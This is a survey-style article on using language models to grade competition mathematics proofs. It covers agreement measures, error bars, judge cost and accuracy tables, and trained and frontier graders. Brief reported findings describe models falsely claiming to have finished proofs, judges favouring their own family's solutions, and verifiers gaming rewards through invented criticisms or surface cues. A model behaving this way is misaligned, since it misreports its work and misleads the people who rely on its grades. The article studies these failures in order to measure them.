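# Language models as judges of competition mathematics: how much the choice of judge matters, and what open-weight and frontier judges cost

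## What a model judge does and how its reliability is measured

A model judge is a large language model that grades written solutions to mathematics problems. Researchers use such judges mostly to test other language models. The tested model writes proofs for a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems used to compare models, and the average of the judge's grades becomes the tested model's score. The problems usually come from competitions. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) each set six problems over two days, with up to seven points for each, and full marks require a complete proof.

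### The task and its variants

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest definition of the task. The judge gets a problem and a candidate solution to grade. It may also get a reference solution, which is a known correct one, and a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn or lose points on that problem. It must find the errors and return a grade from 0 to 7. Ospanov and colleagues call the version with both aids "Full" and the version with neither "Blind".

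A marking scheme can be quite specific. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes one for Problem 2 of USAMO 2025, which asks contestants to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root. The scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to its smallest case, two for a pigeonhole argument (more objects than places, so two objects share a place), two for deducing that some polynomial has two neighbouring coefficients equal to zero, and two for proving that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots. A flawed proof of that last lemma caps the grade at 5, and a solution that only works through examples gets no points. Without the scheme, a judge has to decide which step is the hard one and how many points to give for half of it. Ma and colleagues test judges with no aids, with the reference solution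 alone, with the marking scheme alone, and with both.

Studies also differ in what the judge may answer. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses four ratings (correct, almost, partial, incorrect), worth 7, 6, 1 and 0 points. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) asks for "correct" or "incorrect", and its main results count a solution as correct only if the human grade was 7. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) sets the pass mark at 6. The last two studies both use IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded solutions that Luong and colleagues published. A proof with a human grade of 6 is therefore incorrect in one study and a pass in the other, so their percentages would not be exactly comparable even if they had tested the same judges.

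In all these studies the judge is an *extrinsic evaluator*: a grader outside the model under test, whose grades are the measurement. A model that checks its own work is doing something else, because its criticism feeds back into the solution and the final score still has to come from somewhere. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran an experiment of that second sort. They told models to prove plausible but false statements, then let each model criticise and revise its attempt up to twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 13.8% to 34.8%, while GLM 5.1's barely moved, from 12.1% to 12.5%. The main trouble was that models tried to patch a flawed proof when they should have rejected the statement. (That was the March 2026 edition of the test. On the August edition, GPT-6 Astra never once claimed to have proved a false statement.)

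When an extrinsic evaluator fails, the score itself is wrong, whereas a failure of self-checking visibly lowers the score. The evaluator's error can't be detected from the score alone, so the only remedy is to compare the judge's grades with those of people who have graded the same solutions.

### Why competition proofs need a judge at all

Many older benchmarks avoid the problem by checking only the final answer against a key. This works well for the AIME, a US contest where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and by early 2025 the best models scored about as well on it as top human contestants. But a correct answer can rest on a wrong argument. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) found in *The Open Proof Corpus* that the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30% when the proof had to be correct as well as the final answer. Many olympiad problems also have no final answer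 to check.

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) made the gap famous. Testing began within hours of the release of the USAMO 2025 problems and eventually covered eleven reasoning models, with four attempts per problem. Four experts, all of whom had been on a national IMO team or in the last stage of selection for one, graded the solutions against marking schemes that the team had prepared. Two experts graded each problem. No model earned more than 30% of the points, and seven of the eleven earned less than 5%. Almost every solution nevertheless included a claim of success. The notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 at Problem 2, which contained an admission that it had no rigorous proof.

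The model scores in *Proof or Bluff?* are out of date as a measure of what models can prove, since GPT-5.5 earned 98.2% on USAMO 2026, according to Dekoninck and colleagues in *Beyond Benchmarks*. But *Proof or Bluff?* ends with a smaller experiment that is relevant to judges. Petrov and colleagues gave three model judges of the time the solutions that experts had graded, along with the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a finished evaluation. Two of the three were too inaccurate to be useful. The experts had given QwQ, an open-weight model, an average of 1.2 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave it 23.8 and Claude 3.7 gave it 18.8. With o3-mini as the only judge, QwQ would have ranked first among the eleven models, although the experts' grades put it near the bottom.

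The third judge, o4-mini, came much closer to the experts' grades, and its errors were harder to spot. It gave the May version of DeepSeek-R1 12.0 points where the experts had given 12.6, but it gave OpenAI's o1-pro 12.8 points where they had given 1.2. Petrov and colleagues found that o4-mini, itself an OpenAI model, awarded 41.3% more points to solutions from OpenAI models. This is an instance of self-preference, a judge's tendency to grade its own or its family's solutions too generously. Comparison with the experts' grades exposed the errors of all three judges. These judges are long out of date, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about judges of late 2026.

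Experts don't grade everything, mostly because it would take too much time and money. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck and colleagues needed 13 expert graders and four weeks to grade about 5,000 proofs, and a benchmark that tests every new model needs new grades each time. Even Luong and colleagues, who had access to IMO medallists, describe such experts as expensive and hard to find.

Formal proof checkers are the other alternative. Lean, the best known, is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof with certainty. But it accepts only proofs written in Lean, and contestants and language models normally write prose. Ma and colleagues called automatic translation from prose into Lean brittle in 2025, and Naik and colleagues still thought in April 2026 that it struggled with the ambiguity of ordinary proofs. Models have since become far better at writing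 Lean. On a September 2026 set of 53 research statements, however, the best general-purpose model in *Beyond Benchmarks*, Opus 5.5, proved 47.2% in Lean, whereas the leading model that month got 91.5% of final-answer research questions right. Even better translation will not make a Lean proof a substitute for grading, because the Lean proof establishes that the theorem is true, while a grader has to decide whether the written argument proves it. If a translator fills a gap in the prose without saying so, the Lean proof will not show that the gap was there.

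### Open weights, tokens and prices

That leaves language models, which are either open-weight or closed. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training. A research group can run the model on its own machines or rent it from whichever host charges least. A closed model stays on the servers of its maker or of licensed hosts, at the price they set. Here, a frontier judge is one that runs on one of the strongest closed models of its time. Downloaded parameters never change, so a group can in principle use exactly the same judge years later. This is less certain when the group rents the model, because the host may not run it as requested. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS family of open-weight models has three levels of reasoning effort, but early hosts ignored the setting and ran everything at medium. Dekoninck and colleagues noticed this because they could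 not reproduce OpenAI's published results.

Model makers and hosts charge by the token, a chunk of text that averages somewhat less than an English word. They usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads, and the reasoning before the answer counts as writing. If a judge reads 4,000 tokens of problem, solutions and instructions at $1 per million and writes 10,000 tokens at $10 per million, each grading costs 0.4 cents for reading and 10 cents for writing. A thousand gradings cost $104, nearly all of it for reasoning. A model with a low price per token can therefore still be expensive to use if it reasons at length.

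### Measures of agreement

In a hypothetical set of 100 candidate solutions, human graders consider 30 correct and 70 flawed. Judge A rejects all 100. Judge B accepts 24 of the 30 correct solutions and 7 of the 70 flawed ones.

The simplest measure is pass/fail agreement, the share of solutions on which judge and human make the same decision. Judge B agrees with the humans on 24 passes and 63 fails, for 87% agreement. Judge A gets 70%, though it could give the same verdicts without reading the solutions. Similarly, on Grayzel's sample of 200 real solutions, a judge that failed everything would score 71.5%.

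Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would give if judge and human each kept their overall pass rate but handed out passes at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Judge B passes 31% of solutions and the humans pass 30%. By chance they would both pass 0.31 × 0.30 = 9.3% of the solutions and both fail 0.69 × 0.70 = 48.3%, so chance agreement is 57.6%. Observed agreement is 87%, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576), or 0.69. For Judge A, observed and chance agreement are both 70%, so kappa is 0.

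Balanced accuracy serves the same purpose. It averages the share of correct solutions a judge accepts and the share of flawed solutions it rejects. Judge B accepts 80% of the correct solutions and rejects 90% of the flawed ones, so it scores 85%. Judge A rejects every solution, so its shares are 0% and 100% and it scores 50%, the average score for random guessing.

Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. Judge B accepted 31 solutions, of which 24 were correct, so its precision is 77%, and its recall is 80%. Precision matters most to someone who wants to publish only sound proofs, and recall to someone who wants to avoid discarding good work. "Wrongly accepted" and "wrongly rejected" are better terms for a judge's errors than "false positive" and "false negative", which papers in this field use inconsistently.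 Grayzel calls a flawed proof that the judge passes a false positive, while Naik and colleagues call the same mistake a false negative.

Harder problems affect these measures differently. In the last column below, Judge B still accepts 80% of correct solutions and 10% of flawed ones, but only 10 in 100 solutions are correct, down from 30.

| Measure | Judge A, 30 correct | Judge B, 30 correct | Judge B, 10 correct |
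|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail agreement | 70% | 87% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| Precision | none accepted | 77% | 47% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Agreement goes up, kappa goes down, and more than half of the judge's passes are now mistakes, though the judge itself has not changed. For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that balanced accuracy is the right way to choose a judge. In one of their examples, on detecting rule-breaking responses, one judge caught 76% of violations and cleared 85% of harmless responses, while another caught 57% and cleared 92%. Only 8.3% of the responses were violations, so plain accuracy favoured the second judge, 90% to 85%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the two shares, favoured the first, 81% to 75%. They also simulated 100,000 choices among three random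 judges. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that best ranked the tested models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy does better because the two shares it averages also determine how much of a true difference between two tested models remains after the judge's mistakes.

Their case against kappa is a little weaker here, because they assume that the truth is known, and a human grade on an olympiad proof is only a good approximation to it. Their warning still applies to comparisons between benchmarks. Grayzel treats kappa as the comparable figure across two sets of proofs, with pass rates of 34.1% and 21.6%. A judge with Judge B's error rates would score 0.70 on one and 0.66 on the other, so a difference of a few hundredths between the sets may mean nothing. A set can also consist mostly of passes. On solutions as good as GPT-5.5's at USAMO 2026, a judge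 that *passed* everything would agree with the experts almost every time.

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the rate at which a judge accepts incorrect solutions and the rate at which it rejects correct ones, and not every user will want that weighting.

Grades from 0 to 7 need other measures. Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the judge puts solutions in the same order as the humans. A judge that always gave one point too many would have a perfect rank correlation even though every grade was wrong. Studies therefore also report the mean absolute error, which is the average distance in points from the human grade, and the bias, which is the average of the judge's grade minus the human grade. A positive bias means the judge is lenient on average.

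Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) carries the idea of kappa over to a points scale. The form that Ospanov and colleagues use is equivalent to

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared miss}}{\text{average squared miss by chance}}$$

where a miss is the difference in points between the judge's grade and the human grade. The chance figure is what the average would be if judge and human each gave every grade as often as they do now, but to solutions picked at random. Squaring makes large misses expensive. A miss by three points costs nine times as much as a miss by one. As a rough yardstick, Ospanov and colleagues borrow from educational testing the view that 0.70 is acceptable for automated scoring.

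Self-consistency differs from all of these measures because it compares a judge's verdicts with each other and needs no human verdicts. Naik and colleagues put the same question to a judge three times and count how often all three verdicts match. High self-consistency is desirable but is weak evidence of a good judge on its own, since Judge A would score 100%.

### Sampling error

Every figure of this kind is estimated from a small sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas for the uncertainty. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ independent cases, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For 86% agreement on 200 solutions, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the interval runs from about 81% to 91%, a margin of about 5 points either way. With the same agreement on 1,000 solutions, the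 margin is about 2 points. On 48 solutions, the size of Ospanov and colleagues' hand-made benchmark, it would be about 10 points.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, and in this field they seldom are. Grayzel's 200 solutions answer only 30 problems. If a judge misunderstands the crucial lemma of one problem, it will probably misgrade several solutions to it, and those errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. In the extreme case, where a judge is either right about every solution to a problem or wrong about every one, the 200 solutions would carry no more information than 30, and the margin would be about 12 points. The actual margin is somewhere between 5 and 12 points. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which accounts for how strongly results within a group are correlated. On one reading-comprehension test, with many questions about each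 passage, it was more than three times as large as the naive standard error. Grayzel addresses the same problem by drawing whole problems at random, with all their solutions, and recomputing the result thousands of times to measure how much it varies.

Comparing two judges is easier than measuring either one if both grade the same solutions. Some proofs are hard for every judge, and taking the difference between the two judges' scores on each solution cancels out that shared difficulty. Miller shows that this reduces the variance by a third in a simple case where the scores have a correlation of 0.5. Two judges may therefore differ measurably even if their confidence intervals overlap. Often, though, the data are insufficient to establish a ranking. The six problems in *Proof or Bluff?* separated the best four models from nearly all the rest, but were too few to rank the models within either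 group.

### Humans disagree too

A judge can't be expected to agree with human graders 100% of the time, because the graders do not always agree with one another. *The Open Proof Corpus* reports that two experts gave the same pass or fail verdict on 90.4% of the proofs that both had graded. Exact agreement is much rarer on a 0 to 7 scale. In Ospanov and colleagues' study, the two annotators gave the same grade to 58% of solutions, came within one point on 85% and within two on 94%, and had a QWK of 0.76. Ma and colleagues had more than one expert grade 41% of their solutions, and the grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. They then settled the disagreements by discussion, which should make the final grades more trustworthy than the initial ones.

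A judge that never made a mistake would still be marked wrong wherever the human label was wrong. When Dekoninck and colleagues checked the judge for their test with false statements, it matched a human annotator on 95 of 100 responses, and a second look showed that the human was wrong in three of the other five. That judge only had to classify what a response claimed, which is far easier than finding a gap in a proof, so that proportion may not hold for proof grading.

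The grading scale also limits how closely a judge can match human grades. Luong and colleagues let their human graders use every grade from 0 to 7 but allow the judge only 0, 1, 6 and 7, so the judge cannot give the correct grade to a proof that deserves a 4. They calculate that even the best possible judge would have a mean absolute error of 3.9% on their benchmark.

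## The Open Proof Corpus: accuracy beside price, and small judges trained to grade

The Open Proof Corpus, released in June 2025, included one of the first broad comparisons of judges by both accuracy and price. Newer models have since replaced every judge it compared, so its figures are out of date. The corpus still matters because later groups used its labels to train and test judges.

Dekoninck and colleagues collected 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems. Most of the problems come from high-school olympiads, and a smaller part comes from the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. The olympiad problems vary a lot in difficulty. The best model proved 92% of the Irish olympiad problems but only 18% of those from the IMO shortlist, the pool from which each year's IMO problems come. Six models wrote the proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote nearly a third, and the others were o3, Gemini 2.5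 Pro, Grok 3 Mini and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. Human graders accepted 43% of the proofs.

### How people labelled the proofs

Each grader saw the problem, the official solution if there was one, and the proof without its author's name, then marked the proof correct or incorrect and wrote a short justification. A proof counted as correct if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points, whereas Naik and colleagues require 7 and Grayzel requires 6. Graders could forgive a small computational slip, but they had to fail a proof that called a nontrivial step trivial. They could also abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain, and fewer than 3% of the proofs are marked uncertain.

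After several hundred proofs, the team began showing graders a summary by o4-mini that listed up to four possible problems with the proof but gave no verdict. Graders said it made them faster and better at finding errors. It could also have biased their labels towards o4-mini's opinions, making o4-mini look like a more accurate judge than it is. The team compared how often o4-mini's verdicts matched the graders' before and after the change, and found no significant difference.

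The human agreement figure of 90.4% comes from the roughly one proof in ten that two people graded. If each grader is wrong with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$$

This gives a $p$ of about 5%. The human score of 90.4% in the judge table measures how often one fallible grader agrees with another, so it isn't a ceiling for judges. On the same assumptions, a judge that never made a mistake would match about 95% of the labels. But the assumptions probably make the graders look more accurate than they are. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, and both graders will sometimes miss an error that is easy to overlook and so agree on the wrong label.

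### Accuracy and price

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the judges on 293 proofs. Each judge received the problem, the proof and the 5-point rule, but no reference solution. The costs below are totals in US dollars for the whole test subset, at 2025 prices. A later revision of the paper added the rows for GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out after June 2025.

| Judge | Weights | Agreement, single verdict | Agreement, majority of five | Cost |
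|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 89.3% ± 3.5 | 90.8% ± 3.3 | $117.77 |
| Grok 4 | closed | 88.3% ± 3.7 | 89.8% ± 3.5 | $104.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 85.4% ± 4.0 | 88.1% ± 3.7 | $135.47 |
| OPC-R1-8B | open | 83.8% ± 4.2 | 88.1% ± 3.7 | not given |
| o4-mini | closed | 83.8% ± 4.2 | 85.3% ± 4.1 | $29.57 |
| o3 | closed | 83.1% ± 4.3 | 84.3% ± 4.2 | $93.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 82.7% ± 4.3 | 86.0% ± 4.0 | $86.95 |
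| Qwen3-235B | open | 81.8% ± 4.4 | 84.6% ± 4.1 | $3.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 80.9% ± 4.5 | 82.6% ± 4.3 | $27.70 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | open | 70.7% ± 5.2 | 71.3% ± 5.2 | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | closed | 70.6% ± 5.2 | 75.0% ± 5.0 | $28.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | open | 64.4% ± 5.5 | 63.6% ± 5.5 | not given |
| GPT-4.1 | closed | 61.4% ± 5.6 | 60.8% ± 5.6 | $20.33 |

Price and accuracy were only loosely linked. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost 36 times as much as Qwen3-235B and scored 3.6 points higher. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini each cost between $27 and $30, yet their agreement with the graders ranged from 70.6% to 83.8%. GPT-4.1 cost more than five times as much as Qwen3-235B and was hardly useful, because a judge that rejected every proof would have matched the graders 57% of the time, within a few points of GPT-4.1's accuracy.

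The margins of error are about 4 points either way, so the table does not establish an order among the seven judges from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to DeepSeek-R1. Chance could easily produce GPT-5's 3.9-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not its 7.5-point lead over Qwen3-235B. The margins are also somewhat too small, because most problems in the corpus have several proofs. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised most judges' accuracy by 1 to 4.5 points but did not help the weakest. It brought Qwen3-235B within a point of Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a single verdict.

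The ranking of the judges also changed with the problems. On 560 proofs of Putnam problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 70.9%, and it was still the most expensive judge at $160.95. o4-mini scored 83.8% for $48.31, and GPT-5 scored 83.6% for $89.42. Choosing GPT-5 because of its result on the first test would therefore have cost nearly twice as much as using o4-mini, with no gain in accuracy.

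These results looked far better than those of Petrov and colleagues, who found two of their three judges too inaccurate to use. Dekoninck and colleagues attribute the difference to newer models, a larger set of problems, clearer instructions and an easier task, since their judges gave a pass or fail verdict instead of a grade from 0 to 7.

### When the judge wrote the proof

Four of the judges had also written proofs in the corpus. Their agreement with the human graders varied with the author of the proof:

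| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs | o4-mini's proofs | o3's proofs | Qwen3-235B's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **79.4%** | 87.1% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
| o4-mini | 86.9% | **81.3%** | 83.1% | 84.1% |
| o3 | 85.9% | 84.8% | **76.9%** | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.0% | 81.9% | 79.1% | **84.4%** |

Three of the four judges were least accurate when grading their own proofs (in bold). Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes. That fits the self-preference that Petrov and colleagues saw in o4-mini, but accuracy alone can't show whether these judges graded their own proofs too generously or too harshly.

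The evidence is also weaker than the published margins of error, about 5 points, suggest. Margins that small would require about 260 gradings in each cell, but the subset has only 293 proofs in total, so the calculation must have treated repeated verdicts on the same proof as independent. With about 50 proofs in each cell, the margins would be 8 to 11 points, and most of the differences within a row would be uncertain. The overall pattern is a little more convincing, because if authorship made no difference, three or more of four judges would do worst on their own proofs only about one time in twenty.

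### Training an 8-billion-parameter judge

Dekoninck and colleagues trained the judge OPC-R1-8B themselves. They started from R1-Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen3-8B on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and trained it further by reinforcement learning on 1,733 labelled proofs from the corpus. The model graded each proof ten times, and a grading earned a reward if its verdict matched the human label. Training then made the model more likely to write gradings like those with above-average rewards among the ten. No problem appeared in both the training and the test set, and the team ran the finished model on the test set only once.

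Training raised the model's agreement with the human labels from 70.7% to 83.8% for a single verdict and from 71.3% to 88.1% for a majority of five. With majority voting, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card matched Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the training and test proofs came from the same competitions and authors, and Dekoninck and colleagues warned that the gain might not generalize. Most of the gain did not carry over to the Putnam proofs, where OPC-R1-8B scored 75.0% and its base model 72.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

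Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found a likely reason in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. They wrote a rule that doesn't check the mathematics. It fails a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", otherwise passes it if the text contains three hyphens in a row, and fails everything else. The rule matched 65.1% of the labels in the corpus's test set, more than GPT-4.1 did. It works because models usually got geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, separate sections with a line of hyphens. A small classifier trained on numerical summaries of the texts reached 75.3%, more than Claude Sonnet 4. A judge trained on this corpus can be rewarded for learning the same cues.

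Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested OPC-R1-8B in *ProofVerifier*. It scored 82.0% on the corpus's test set, close to the original figure. On their own set of 238 human-labelled proofs, it scored 64.6%, while the base model it was trained from scored 71.6%. They were promoting a rival judge, and their test set came from the same pipeline as that rival's training data. This could favour the rival, but it does not explain why OPC-R1-8B did worse than its base model.

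### What training changes, and what a prompt changes

Mahdavi and colleagues also used the corpus to train a larger open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, as a judge. They tested it on 204 human-graded proofs from three 2025 contests (the USAMO, the IMO and a university competition), where correct proofs were scarce. They also tested it on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of these solutions had the right answer and half a wrong one, so a judge that accepted solutions at random would have a precision of 50%.

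They compared a lenient prompt from the Open Proof Corpus with a strict one from a system that other researchers had built around Gemini. The strict prompt instructs the judge to accept a solution only if every step is rigorously justified. Each figure is based on the majority of five verdicts.

| Qwen3-30B as judge | Precision, contest proofs | Recall, contest proofs | Precision, final answers | Recall, final answers |
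|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient prompt, untrained | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Strict prompt, untrained | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| Lenient prompt, trained | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Strict prompt, trained | 49.7% | 95.8% | 66.3% | 22.7% |

With the lenient prompt, the untrained judge accepted nearly every correct proof, but more than three quarters of the proofs it accepted were flawed. Training more than doubled its precision and made the choice of prompt much less important. But the strict prompt achieved about as much without training. On 429 proofs from ProofBench, the benchmark of Ma and colleagues, training did somewhat better than the strict prompt, with recall of 66% instead of 56% at similar precision.

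After training with the lenient prompt, the judge rejected far more solutions on the final-answer set, but the ones it accepted were hardly more likely to have the right answer. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that training mostly recalibrated the judge. It seems to have learned to penalise missing justifications, and its mathematical ability probably did not improve. The fall in recall on this set is less serious than it looks, because a judge should reject a bad argument even when it reaches the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B, which is also open-weight but larger and not trained to grade, did better on this set. It reached 86.2% precision with the lenient prompt, although it had written some of the solutions itself.

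The choice of prompt also greatly affected how GPT-OSS-120B graded. On the contest proofs, the strict prompt raised its precision from 46.3% to 94.1% and cut its recall from 99.2% to 45.1%. Two groups that use the same model with different prompts can therefore have, in effect, different judges. Asking the model to check a proof step by step, and to pass it only if every step passed, had a similar effect on ProofBench, where precision rose from 74% to 89% and recall fell from 79% to 36%.

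### Choosing among several proofs

A judge can also pick the best of several proofs, which only requires ranking them correctly. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs per problem and then choose one. A proof picked at random was correct 26% of the time. The chosen proof was correct 36% of the time when o4-mini graded each proof separately and took the best, and 47% of the time when it compared the proofs in pairs.

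Mahdavi and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-OSS-120B and a newer version of Qwen3-235B and found that no method was consistently better. Separate grading improved with more verdicts per proof, up to about 32, then levelled off. Averaging the grades of different models generally did no better than using the best single model. One of their two test sets had only 29 problems, so a single problem changed the result by 3.4 points. This sensitivity may be why earlier studies had disagreed about which method was better.

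The two methods differ more clearly in how many calls they make to the judge. With 256 proofs to choose from, comparing every pair takes 32,640 calls, and grading each proof 32 times takes 8,192. Mahdavi and colleagues combined the methods by using a knockout tournament to narrow the proofs to 16, then having the judge grade each of those 32 times. This took fewer than 800 calls in total. On Problem 2 of USAMO 2025, which GPT-OSS-120B could barely solve, the combined method picked a correct proof half the time.

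They also had GPT-5 grade 48 attempts by GPT-OSS-120B at two of the hardest problems of that contest. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them. Its accuracy was therefore 85%, even though every proof it passed was wrong. Neither giving it a reference solution nor taking the majority of five verdicts fixed this. Mahdavi and colleagues advise having a person check the accepted proofs whenever correct solutions are rare.

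### A second model that checks the criticism

DeepSeek set out to fix another weakness of rewarding a judge for the right verdict. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-weight model that writes and grades proofs. To provide training data for its verifier, mathematical experts scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier had to list the problems it found and then give a score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the experts', so giving 0.5 to a fatally flawed proof earned half the full reward.

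A verifier trained this way can learn to give a flawed proof the right low score while citing errors that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's written criticisms and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. It checks whether the alleged errors exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing errors lowered the reward even when the score was right. The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier gave those ratings itself, so the rise partly reflects the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier rates highly.

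The verifier and meta-verifier could also label new proofs without people. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no problems in any analysis, the proof got a 1. Unclear cases were sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labels.

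Shao and colleagues trained the verifier on experts' scores and report that the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but they give no figure for the verifier's agreement with human grades. The human evidence is indirect and comes from the results of the full system, which used the verifier to choose among its proofs. The system solved five of the six problems of IMO 2025, and experts gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam. A system can reach such scores with a verifier that ranks proofs well but grades too generously or too harshly overall, so the scores don't establish how well the verifier would judge other models' proofs.

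### Trained graders in 2026

Expert labels are expensive, and the small graders of 2026 differ mainly in how their makers avoided paying for them. Yang and colleagues collected five verdicts on each proof from three models and kept the proof only if all five agreed. They then grouped the proofs by source, author and method of generation, had people check a sample from each group, and discarded the whole group if people and models disagreed too often. They kept 18 of the 30 groups, and in those, people and models agreed 94.3% of the time on average. The checking took under 100 hours, while labeling everything by hand would have taken an estimated 1,200 or more.

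From this they trained graders with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and tested them against human labels on three sets. The largest scored 82.4% on their own set (up from 72.5% for its base model), 81.3% on the Open Proof Corpus and 69.4% on ProofBench. The gains carry over better than those of OPC-R1-8B, but the errors lean toward accepting flawed proofs. On their own set, the 8-billion-parameter version rejected only about 57% of the flawed proofs, compared with about 44% for its base model.

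*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used no human labels. Claude models wrote proofs that paired each prose step with a line of Lean code, without seeing Lean's response. Lean then found the first step that failed, and another model call separated mathematical errors from faults in the code. The training data consist of the prose steps, labelled correct before the first mathematical error and incorrect from that step onward. The labels are noisy. Claude Opus 5 reviewed a sample from the two largest classes of error and judged 26 of 60 supposedly wrong steps to be sound.

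Even so, training on the labels improved a grader with 4 billion parameters. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested it on the human grades of IMO-GradingBench, counting only full marks as correct, and its balanced accuracy rose from 53.8%, barely better than guessing, to 66.4%. The same training on an older set of human-labelled solutions to short-answer problems gave 57.0%, and a longer run that ended with the Lean-based data reached 71.8%. In October 2026, frontier judges were still far ahead of these small trained graders. Four closed models from that year, prompted without special training for the task, scored between 80.7% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 85.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) on the same benchmark.

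Some users of small graders don't train them to grade. *QED-Nano* (2026), a report on teaching a 4-billion-parameter model to write proofs, describes a search for a grader to supply the rewards. GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort did about as well as the alternatives and was much cheaper and faster. But the comparison that decided the choice used grades from Gemini 3 Pro instead of human grades, and it ignored constant differences in severity between graders. Those differences are harmless in this kind of training, but they would shift every score in a benchmark.

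NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra is much larger, with 550 billion parameters. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained one version of it on 414,890 examples, more than half of them gradings of proofs, and another by reinforcement learning on writing proofs. Both versions are open-weight, and both served as verifiers in a system that entered IMO 2026. Each graded every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 scores were perfect.

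Official IMO graders then marked the six submitted proofs, which makes this a small but unusually good test. They gave 30 of 42 points, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The verifiers' scores had implied about 32, and a separate jury of models that graded the proofs after the contest also arrived at about 32. Both overestimates came from Problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. If they are right, adding more model judges would not have exposed the error.

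## IMO-Bench: final answers, average scores and single proofs

Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, matched human graders on 98.9% of final answers. When it graded full proofs, its average scores for the tested models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.93 or higher. But when it sorted single proofs into four grades, it agreed with the humans only 44.3% of the time. These figures come from the November 2025 paper in which Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced IMO-Bench. The suite consists of IMO-AnswerBench (400 problems with short answers), IMO-ProofBench (60 problems that require proofs) and IMO-GradingBench (the 1,000 graded solutions that Grayzel and Naik and colleagues later used). Any of these results could be cited as evidence that model judges agree with experts, but they justify very different uses of a judge.

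### Comparing final answers

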